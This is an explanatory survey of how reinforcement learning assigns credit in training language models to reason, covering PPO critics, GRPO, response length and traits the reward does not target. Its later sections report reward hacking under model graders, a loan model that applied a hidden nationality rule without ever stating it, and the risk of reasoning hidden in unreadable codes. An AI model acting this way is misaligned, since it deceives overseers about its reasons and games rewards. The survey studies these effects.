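The reasoning critic improved training modestly. The policy trained with it averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.9%, with individual runs ranging from 50.4% to 51.2%. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the reasoning critic, so its one-point lead over the ordinary critic is only slightly larger than the spread between runs. Each training step with the reasoning critic also required 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times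 as much as GRPO.

The critic of Manvi and colleagues receives up to 31 other responses to the same prompt, each with its score, before it estimates values in a new response. Its squared errors in the first, middle and last thirds of a response were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02, less than half those of the ordinary critic. Prediction loss fell by roughly 10% with each doubling of the number of other responses. Giving the critic the correct answer instead of other responses helped less, which again suggests that it needs information about how the policy is likely to continue.

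Their training experiment at $\lambda=0$, described earlier, is the strongest evidence here that a critic's accuracy affects learning, because only the critic changed. The better critic raised the model's accuracy from 11.5% to 29.3% on AIME 2025, and from 71.5% to 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. GRPO reached 19.0% on AIME 2025 and 79.6% on MATH-500, but that comparison is less fair because the critic could use dozens of extra scored responses for each prompt.

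Reward redistribution needs no separate critic. Ielanskyi and colleagues divide a response into segments. After each segment, they compute the probability that the policy would now give the known correct answer and the probability that it would write out a reference solution. The changes in these probabilities across a segment determine its share of the reward, and the shares add up to one. The policy doesn't have to generate extra text, but training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as it did without redistribution.

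The results were mixed. A 4-billion-parameter model started at 69.2% on AIME 2024 and reached 85.0% with GRPO and 90.8% with redistribution. Redistribution also scored higher on AIME 2026, at 47.5% against 44.2%, but slightly lower on AIME 2025, at 58.3% against 60.0%. With 30 problems and eight responses to each, the AIME 2025 difference is four responses out of 240. The method also needs a reference solution, and it can undervalue a response that is progressing toward the right answer by a different method. Unlike errors in a baseline, these errors do not cancel out, because each token's update depends directly on its segment's share.

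### Does better step credit explain TPPO's gain?

Wang and colleagues' own method, TPPO, changes how the critic arrives at its estimate. An ordinary critic estimates the value afresh at each token. TPPO's critic produces an increment at each token, adds up all the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. The total represents the logarithm of the odds of success, $V/(1-V)$. Bayes' rule explains why adding makes sense:

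$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\,R=1)}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\,R=0)}$$

A token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its frequency in successful continuations to its frequency in failed ones. In the four-step example, the mistake lowered the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, so the odds fell by a factor of 21, from 9 to 3/7. If the policy always succeeds when it avoids the mistake, the mistake appears in every failed continuation and in one in 21 successful ones, which gives the same factor. However, the critic must learn its increments from final scores alone, and they are not guaranteed to match the true ones.

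TPPO's critic judged steps only slightly better than an ordinary critic. In the fixed-policy test, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary critic, and 53.9% of the time when the change was larger than one standard error. Yet average mathematics scores rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

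A small improvement in this measure could still be important, because the measure counts trivial and decisive changes equally. If 6% of changes were decisive and a critic was right about all of those and at chance on the rest, it would score 53%. The gap between the two critics was also wider during full training, at 4 to 7 percentage points in the last four stages, although each critic was tested on its own policy's responses. TPPO still outperformed PPO when Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, where the critic's estimates for individual steps matter most.

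But the main experiments used $\lambda=1$, where a better critic can only reduce noise. Other groups gained little from better critics at or near this setting. Manvi and colleagues saw no gain on AIME 2025 at $\lambda=0.99$. The reasoning critic of Shan and colleagues, also at $\lambda=1$, chose the best of several steps much more often than an ordinary critic did, but added only about one point to the final score. A gain of seven or eight points from a much smaller improvement in judging steps would be surprising.

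Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's in the last four stages. TPPO can get the sign right without being good at judging steps, because its value estimate is a probability. At $\lambda=1$, the reward minus the estimate is therefore positive throughout a correct response and negative throughout a wrong one. An ordinary critic's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If it is 1.05 during a correct response, the advantage is −0.05 and training discourages that response.

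One of their experiments supports this explanation. They limited an ordinary critic's output to between 0 and 1 and trained it with a loss function suited to probabilities. Training improved, even though the same change had left the critic at 50.7% in the fixed-policy test. TPPO improved training further, so adding up increments must also help.

That contribution may be smoothness, since an estimate that changes slowly may make updates steadier. In the statistics that Wang and colleagues report, a typical increment is about 0.002, which moves an estimate of 50% by only 0.05 percentage points. Such increments can add up over hundreds of tokens, but they are probably too small to capture a collapse within one sentence, like the one in the trigonometry response. TPPO's runs did have smaller gradients than PPO's, and the policy's output stayed varied for longer, which can keep training from settling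 too early on a mediocre method.

The training setup can also make nearly as much difference as TPPO did. Shan and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model as Wang and colleagues, and five benchmarks clearly appear in both papers. On these, TPPO averaged 46.7% and GRPO 40.1% in Wang and colleagues' runs, but GRPO averaged 46.1% in Shan and colleagues' runs. The two groups used different training problems and settings, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that TPPO's lead might shrink considerably against stronger baselines. Wang and colleagues also report a single score for each method, with no spread across repeated runs.

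### Why GRPO does well without step-level credit

GRPO roughly matches PPO with an ordinary critic in these experiments. It scored 38.5% against 37.5% in the 8-billion-parameter comparison by Wang and colleagues, and 50.0% against 50.9% in the repeated runs by Shan and colleagues. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that an algorithm loses little by dropping its critic if the critic barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. SPPO, a variant of PPO that learns one value per prompt and uses it for every token, also scored about the same as PPO in the tests by Wang and colleagues, at 38.0%, which fits this explanation.

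In theory, the undeserved credit that GRPO gives to individual steps is also mostly noise. Its baseline, the group's mean score, always reflects the current policy, whereas a critic can lag behind because the policy changes at every update. Shan and colleagues estimate that GRPO takes about 0.6 times as much computation as PPO per training step, and the savings can be used to sample more responses and average out the noise.

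Step-level credit can still be useful. VinePPO beat GRPO with the same number of training responses, and so did PPO with Manvi and colleagues' critic at $\lambda=0$. Both also used information from additional scored responses, which an ordinary critic does not receive. GRPO's strong results are therefore better evidence that ordinary critics are weak than that knowing which steps mattered has little value.

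## Response length: a theorem and its tests

The formula that distributes credit can change response length, even when the reward has nothing to do with length. It may have contributed to the pattern seen when DeepSeek trained the first version of R1, as the model's responses grew steadily longer while its accuracy rose. Many researchers took that growth as a sign of more careful reasoning.

At every position, the policy either writes a special token that ends the response or writes another token and continues. Training lengthens responses if it makes the end token less likely at points where the policy might have stopped.

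### A loss that falls with length

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO favours long responses when rewards are negative and short ones when rewards are positive. They reason from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. At the start of an update, a response's loss is the negative of its tokens' average advantage.

In the $\lambda$ formula, the last term, $\delta_T=R-\hat V_T$, enters the advantage of the final token with weight 1, the one before it with weight $\lambda$, and so on back to the start. Its total weight is

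$$1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{T-1}=\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}\approx\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0.95$ this is about 20 for any response of realistic length. Averaging over $T$ tokens gives the theorem:

$$L_{\text{avg}}\approx-\frac{\delta_T}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. Suppose the final reward is 1 below the critic's last estimate, so $\delta_T=-1$. With $\lambda=0.95$, the average loss is 0.02 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.01 for one of 2,000. If $\delta_T=+1$, the losses are −0.02 and −0.01, and the shorter response has the lower one.

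At $\lambda=0.95$, the error term can reach $20\epsilon$, which exceeds 0.02 once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.001. It gets that large only if the critic's estimate keeps moving in the same direction at every token. Each change after the first few dozen has a total weight of about 20, so the weighted changes add up to nearly 20 times the difference between the critic's last and first estimates. The average loss is therefore close to $-(R-\hat V_1)/(T(1-\lambda))$. It is still inversely proportional to length, but it depends on the critic's first estimate instead of its last.

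### Is a lower loss a push towards length?

A lower average loss for long responses does not by itself make responses longer. The optimizer changes the probabilities of tokens in the sampled responses and cannot swap one finished response for another. In the example, the 2,000-token response has half the loss of the shorter one, but the update still lowers the probabilities of its last tokens. Whether responses get longer depends on how the update changes the probability of stopping compared with that of continuing.

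Suppose the policy never solves a problem, so every response gets −0.5. At some point it can stop, or it can write 100 more tokens and then stop. The critic gives the same estimate at every token, and $\lambda=0.95$. Leaving out the division by length, the pushes are:

| Critic's estimate | Push on stopping | Push on continuing | Responses become |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (too high) | −0.2 | −0.001 | longer |
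| −0.5 (correct) | 0 | 0 | no change |
| −0.7 (too low) | +0.2 | +0.001 | shorter |

The real reward counts in full if the policy stops, but if it continues, the reward's weight at this point falls to 0.006 and the critic's unchanging estimates contribute nothing. A critic whose estimates are too high therefore penalizes stopping much more than continuing.

So PPO can push response length in the direction that Fatemi and colleagues predict, but the push comes from the critic's error combined with a $\lambda$ below 1. At $\lambda=1$ the two pushes are equal and cancel. The theorem assumes the critic's error by taking $\delta_T$ to have the same sign as the reward. With an exact critic, $\delta_T$ would average zero. Fatemi and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the critic starts near zero and that a penalty on fast changes keeps its estimates between zero and the true value, so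 they are too high when rewards are negative and too low when rewards are positive.

### Four problems the model never solved

To test the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on four olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. They chose problems that the model failed even with extensive sampling, so the reward was −0.5 every time. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. The researchers call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes responses longer.

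The growth is informative because a constant reward does not favour any response over another. The link between length and loss is weaker evidence, because averaging a fixed total over more tokens lowers the loss whatever caused the extra tokens, and the loss also falls as the critic learns to predict −0.5. Once the critic has learned this, the pressure towards longer responses should disappear. Measuring the critic's error during the run would test the explanation more directly.

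In a run with $\lambda=1$, the critic's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to $\lambda=1$ and recommend a lower value. But with a single final reward and no discounting, the target at $\lambda=1$ is the reward itself, −0.5 at every token, so something else in the training setup must have caused the growth.

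Training with GRPO on four unsolvable problems instead quickly shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When every response in a group is wrong, the reward has no effect on the update, which left only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues then proposed a second training phase on problems that the model sometimes solves, where the theorem predicts shorter responses. They trained two R1-distilled models with PPO on just eight problems from MATH:

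| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger one. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on every mathematics benchmark, though the paper describes it as preserved or improved. Average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and engineering questions. The researchers had also picked checkpoints that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy. Even so, responses became much shorter with only a small loss of accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks,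 after fewer than 60 training steps.

The shortening is not strong evidence for the theorem, because accurate credit could also have shortened the responses. A response without a boxed answer scored −1, including any that hit the 20,000-token limit before answering, so shorter responses could earn more reward. GRPO, which has neither a critic nor a $\lambda$, also shortened responses when Fatemi and colleagues trained on small sets of solvable AIME problems.

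### When long reasoning collapsed

A month earlier, Yuan and colleagues had reported the opposite problem, the collapse to short responses described above. Their reward depended only on the final answer, so they looked for the cause in the advantages. The advantages were most inflated for early tokens, and they concluded that the policy came to favour them and so wrote less.

That inference is flawed in the same way as the one from the average loss, because an upward bias shared by every option at a given position cancels out. A better explanation is that their critic underrated unfinished text. This is the case in the bottom row of the table of stopping and continuing, where stopping gets the larger upward push.

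The second cause they name is the decay of the reward signal in the critic's training target, which keeps this error in place. To fix these problems, they pretrained the critic and set $\lambda=1$ for its target. After pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, standard PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, PPO with critic pretraining alone 29.4%, PPO with both repairs 41.9% and GRPO 35.8%. The step from 29.4% to 41.9% may not measure what it seems to. In another test, Yuan and colleagues kept $\lambda=1$ for the critic and varied it only for the policy:

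| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

The $\lambda=1$ run and the pretraining-only run scored the same on AIME and on a set of science questions, so the pretraining-only run may have used $\lambda=1$ throughout, including for the critic's target. If so, the gain to 41.9% came from less noisy credit for the policy, and these experiments don't separately test the decay in the critic's target.

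*VAPO* ties the policy's $\lambda$ to response length. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) gives the rule as $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha T)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. $T(1-\lambda)$ then equals $1/\alpha$, so the average loss in the theorem no longer depends on length. The rule also brings $\lambda$ close to 1 in long responses, which narrows the gap between the push on stopping and the push on writing another 100 tokens.

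### Dividing by response length

GRPO's standard formula has its own length effect. It averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so each token's update is weighted by $A_i/T_i$, where $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $T_i$ is its length in tokens. If a wrong response has an advantage of −0.4, each token's weight is −0.0004 when the response has 1,000 tokens and −0.0001 when it has 4,000.

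Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by response length favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

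The experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each. Responses lengthened under both, but GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO stopped that growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions at once, the experiment does not show the effect of removing only the division by length.

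Fatemi and colleagues reject this explanation because a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. That is true of the loss, where $T$ terms of $A/T$ add up to $A$ at any length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument is about the gradient. The policy gradient gives every token the full advantage, so dividing by length changes the direction of the update. Fatemi and colleagues rely on the same $1/T$ factor in their own theorem, which shows that the shorter of two correct responses generally gets the stronger push on its first token.

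They also offer an alternative explanation, that a wrong response lowers the probability of its end token and so leads to longer responses. This explanation omits that uniform credit also lowers the probability of every earlier token, including those the policy wrote at points where it could have stopped.

The policy gradient shows what the division does in total. Ignoring the standard deviation and clipping, and writing $b$ for the prompt's current success rate, the average update is

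$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\right]$$

with $b$ held fixed. The policy trains as if its reward were $(R-b)/T$. The baseline no longer cancels, because $1/T$ depends on tokens that the policy has yet to write.

A right response now gets $(1-b)/T$, which is larger for short responses, and a wrong one gets $-b/T$, which is closer to zero for long ones. These opposing biases cancel if right and wrong responses to a prompt have the same distribution of lengths, because the advantages then average zero at every length. This holds even on a hard prompt, where the many wrong responses each get a small negative advantage and the few right ones each get a large positive one. Low accuracy alone therefore does not lengthen responses, contrary to what *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language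 Model Reasoning* (2025) infers from the same formula.

The division does matter when length and accuracy are related. Suppose a prompt's success rate is 50% overall, but 30% for 1,000-token responses and 20% for 4,000-token ones. Accurate credit would discourage the longer responses more. With the division, their average effective reward is $-0.3/4{,}000=-0.000075$, compared with $-0.2/1{,}000=-0.0002$ for the shorter ones, so training discourages the longer responses less, even though they are less accurate.

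Without the division, GRPO amplifies whatever relation between length and success already exists. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, add up the pushes on all the tokens that continue a response and subtract the pushes on the end tokens. For a group of $G$ responses whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

$$G\,\sigma\,(\bar T_{\text{right}}-\bar T_{\text{wrong}})$$

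where $\bar T$ is the average length. Responses lengthen if the right ones are longer than the wrong ones, and shorten if they are shorter. Length then behaves like any other trait that rises or falls with success. The count is rough, because it gives a token in mid-sentence, where the policy would hardly ever stop, as much weight as one at a natural ending.

*EviRover* (2026) and *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) object to the common alternative of averaging over all the tokens in a group, which gives long responses more weight and leaves the positive and negative pushes unbalanced. But the policy gradient has this imbalance too, since a longer response contains more choices to adjust. The practical drawback is noise, because a few very long responses can dominate an update.

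The two biases of the division also stop offsetting each other when the update excludes mostly wrong responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With common settings, GSPO clips more wrong responses than right ones, which leaves mainly the bias towards short right answers. In training runs that differed only in the loss, a vision-language model's responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data prevented the collapse, so the reward also influenced length.

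### When longer responses are better

Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by the response's length. With this change, a 30-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 11,014 tokens instead of 6,757, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 76.3% instead of 59.2%. As in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, GSPO's original formula had shortened reasoning that the model needed.

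Deliberately rewarding length can also help. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained models using PPO with an added reward for writing more intermediate steps. All the models they tested began to backtrack and check their work, and a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose by 10%. With the outcome reward alone, only one model did this, and only in mathematics.

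But GRPO's division by response length made wrong answers longer with no clear gain, since Dr. GRPO removed much of the extra length and scored about the same. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales rewards to discourage length, and in many settings its models wrote shorter responses than GRPO's and scored higher. Longer responses help when the policy uses the extra tokens to find or check an answer, but average length doesn't show whether it does.

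When another model grades the responses, much of the growth can come from the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses to medical questions became 4.1 times as long under a weak grader and 2.8 times as long under a strong one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that responses on legal and financial tasks grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900 with every grader tested. In one run in the same paper, responses instead shrank from 808 tokens to about one token in 40 steps, and the model scored below the baseline.

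Developers can add a length penalty to the reward, but the credit formula can magnify it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes GRPO runs with a bonus for short right answers and a penalty on long wrong ones. Every run with the penalty eventually collapsed in length and accuracy, even when the penalty's weight was 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why the weight hardly mattered. When the policy cannot yet solve a problem and all the responses in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, so training favors shorter responses. The division scales those differences to the same size whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.10.

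## Training experiments on traits and reasoning the reward does not target

Properties other than length can also change when the reward depends only on the answer. Researchers have measured whether models defer to a user's suggestion, which features become active inside the network, and whether written reasoning still affects the answer. Most of these experiments use GRPO or a similar algorithm, so they test uniform credit and provide little evidence about a critic's errors.

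### Following a user's hints

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four answer options, such as $(36+22)\times 6$. Each prompt also contained a hint, such as a claim that another person had suggested option D. Depending on the condition, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control condition had no hints. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 for anything else. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

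The researchers measured the influence of hints using 512 questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it and when the hint named another wrong option. The difference between the two rates is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

| Hints in training | Runs that ended up following nearly every wrong hint |
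|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| 10% correct | 0 of 3 |
| 25% correct | 0 of 3 |
| 50% correct | 1 of 3 |
| 75% correct | 2 of 3 |
| 90% correct | 2 of 3 |

Soubki and colleagues present this as trait hitchhiking, because the reward is computed without regard to the hint. Their introductory example is the widowbird's long tail, which accompanies fitness without contributing to it. Copying a hint, however, can itself earn reward. With four options, copying a hint that is right 50% of the time beats guessing, copying one that is right 25% of the time does no better, and copying one that is right 10% of the time does worse. The habit appeared only where copying beat guessing. Accurate credit would also have reinforced it, at least while the model was still bad at arithmetic.

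The faster the model learns arithmetic, the sooner copying the hint stops being reinforced. Let $p$ be the share of correct hints and $b$ the policy's current success rate. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response that copies the hint has an average advantage of $p-b$. With $p=0.5$, this is $0.5-0.25=+0.25$ for a policy that guesses, and it turns negative once the policy gets more than half the questions right. Chance differences in the early batches may therefore determine whether the model ends up copying or doing the arithmetic, which would explain why runs in the same condition ended so differently.

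A run in which the model learns to copy hints can also get stuck. If all eight responses follow the same hint, they get the same score, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The control runs learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the test questions correctly without hints, so copying hints that are correct half the time earns only about half the reward the model could get. It probably stays stuck because it no longer samples other approaches. Misattributed credit may have contributed, since uniform credit also reinforces any bad arithmetic written before a copied answer that happens to be correct. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no condition with more accurate credit.

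Three runs per condition are also too few to show that better hints make the habit more likely, since the results at 50% and 90% differ by a single run.

### Features inside the network

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits that a reader cannot see in the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active on only some text. Before training, they chose 15 of the 32,768 features in a middle layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. Five had the strongest positive correlation with correct answers to school-level math problems, five the strongest negative correlation, and five almost no correlation.

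They then trained only the later layers, using GRPO for 20 updates, so the same text always produced the same feature activity. Average activity could therefore change only if the model wrote different text. Positively correlated features generally became more active and negatively correlated ones less active, while uncorrelated features stayed close to their starting levels overall. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

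The experiment's results matched the Price equation, as expected. They also showed that a feature's correlation with reward before training indicated which way the feature would change. Those correlations were modest, at about 0.25 to 0.27 for the positive group and −0.37 to −0.40 for the negative group.

The researchers did not work out what the features represent, so it is unclear what changed. One feature might track sound arithmetic, and another the answer format the grader checks for. Both would contribute to success, so accurate credit would reinforce both. A third might track a turn of phrase that accompanies good solutions without contributing to their success.

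### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether outcome rewards make written reasoning more useful. They defined one measure of whether the reasoning affects the model's answer and another of whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning.

The first is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it gave after the full reasoning. If $p_k$ is that probability after $k$ of the $T$ reasoning tokens, causal importance is

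$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. The score is near zero if the answer was about as likely at the start of the reasoning as at the end.

Because the score is an average, it depends on where the decisive step occurs. If the step comes a tenth of the way through the text and the model spends the rest checking it, the score is a tenth of what it would be if the same step came at the end. A low score can therefore mean that the model settled the question early in its reasoning rather than that it ignored the reasoning.

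The second measure is sufficiency. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts produce the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency in 17. Each measure held steady or rose in the rest, but causal importance ended below 0.1 in 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

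Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This control supports the measures without relying on cutting off responses midway. It suggests that where both measures were low, the model could learn the task about as well without writing any reasoning.

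The falling scores can be explained without misattributed credit. As a model learns to answer from the question alone, its final answer becomes highly probable before it writes anything, so the causal importance of its reasoning falls. Once the reasoning no longer changes the chance of success, neither accurate nor uniform credit reinforces or discourages it on average, so an outcome reward does not stop it from becoming vague.

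Text can also improve accuracy without being a valid explanation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on the intermediate steps of a formal solver, which let them check each step. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on corrupted steps, which were unrelated to the problem, did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Further training with GRPO produced more correct solutions but did not make the steps more valid.

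Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, for eight tasks with scores near zero, they first trained the model on small sets of worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They then ran reinforcement learning as before. With 64 worked solutions, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions.

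The higher accuracy suggests that good reasoning would have helped on these tasks from the start, but that the model hardly ever produced any. An outcome reward can only reinforce what the policy writes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed the effect of this limit by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. One model went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, another went from 0.5% to 10%, and a third never produced it before or after training.

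The other remedy adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Training with either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because this reward doesn't depend on the answer alone, the model might find ways to score well without reasoning better. For example, it could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting restatements of the question, and sufficiency still improved. A model might also raise causal importance by delaying a decision it could have made at once, which would be harder to detect.

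### Vestigial reasoning

Reasoning is vestigial if training keeps it when the model no longer needs it, like an organ that has lost its function. Biddulph proposed this idea in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), drawing on an experiment from Arditi and colleagues' *Do models say what they learn?* (2025).

Arditi and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write an analysis of a loan application and then approve or reject it. Using GRPO, they rewarded the model mainly for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with smaller rewards for using the right format. Within about 150 updates the model had learned the rule, which it followed in 99.5% of new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually when restating the applicant's details.

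Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its analysis, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to decide immediately. Its decisions agreed with the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept roughly half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format.

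Another test by Arditi and colleagues complicates this interpretation. They took 1,200 responses whose analysis did not mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and had the model decide again with the original analysis in place. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. So the analysis strongly affected the decision when it was present, even though the model could often apply the rule without it.

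The analysis seems to have applied the rule without stating it. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded income by \$1,090, the model called the gap a minor concern, but it described the same gap as a sign of financial strain for an otherwise identical American. Such text makes the rewarded decision more likely, so accurate credit would reinforce it too. The analysis is therefore only partly "vestigial".

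The idea better explains what happens once a model can answer correctly with or without its reasoning. If 99.5% of sampled responses are correct, about 96% of groups of eight contain no mistakes, and correctness gives GRPO no training signal in those groups. Useless sentences remain because neither uniform nor accurate credit removes them.

Biddulph also argues that training reinforces reasoning that correlated with success early on, whether or not it caused the success. Arditi and colleagues have some preliminary evidence for this. They repeated the training with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model tended to use the attribute in its analysis more after training if doing so had correlated with correct decisions beforehand, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, one rule approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income.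 A model that considers income in its analysis will usually favour applicants with money to spare, whom this rule rejects. The changes were modest, and the researchers used another model to judge whether an analysis used the attribute.

One reader of Biddulph's post objected that vestigial reasoning would mostly disappear under a length penalty, if the training rewarded only outcomes and the test inputs resembled the training ones. The loan experiment had no such penalty. Biddulph agreed that a penalty would probably work, and expected the loan model to end up writing no analysis. He advised against it because it would reward a model for packing its reasoning into fewer words, perhaps in a code that people cannot read. It would also remove text that still offers some evidence of how the model once reached its decisions.

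The objection is convincing for tasks as simple as this one. The R1-distilled models described earlier, whose responses became half as long with only a few points of accuracy lost, also suggest that much reasoning text is dispensable. But a length penalty applies to useful reasoning too, and accuracy can collapse along with length, as it did in some runs. A penalty could either raise or lower the risk of hidden codes, since longer text also leaves more room to hide something, but neither side tested this.

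### Random rewards

Random rewards are unrelated to any trait, so if a trait reliably increases when a model is trained on them, something else must be the cause, such as the training algorithm, the prompts or the model's existing tendencies.

Training can cause large changes in traits and reasoning that the reward does not target. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In the best-known result on random rewards, training on them raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Clay and colleagues note that rewards unrelated to correctness also made the model write more of its reasoning as computer code. Llama and OLMo models gained little accuracy or became less accurate.

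One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the Qwen model did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, so its starting accuracy was probably an underestimate. Part of the apparent gain may only be the model adapting to the test format.

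Mao and colleagues compared random rewards with correct ones on snapshots of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. They tested on newly generated problems, so memorized answers cannot explain the gains. On early snapshots, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. By the end of the main stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones added 4.3. On a slightly later snapshot, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and four of eight runs reached 59% or more. This was the largest gain from random rewards among the twelve later snapshots tested. On another of the twelve, random rewards lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on average.

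*Exploration vs Exploitation* suggests accuracy as an explanation, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. Accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because the two OLMo-2 snapshots described earlier gained different amounts even though they trained on identical responses and rewards.

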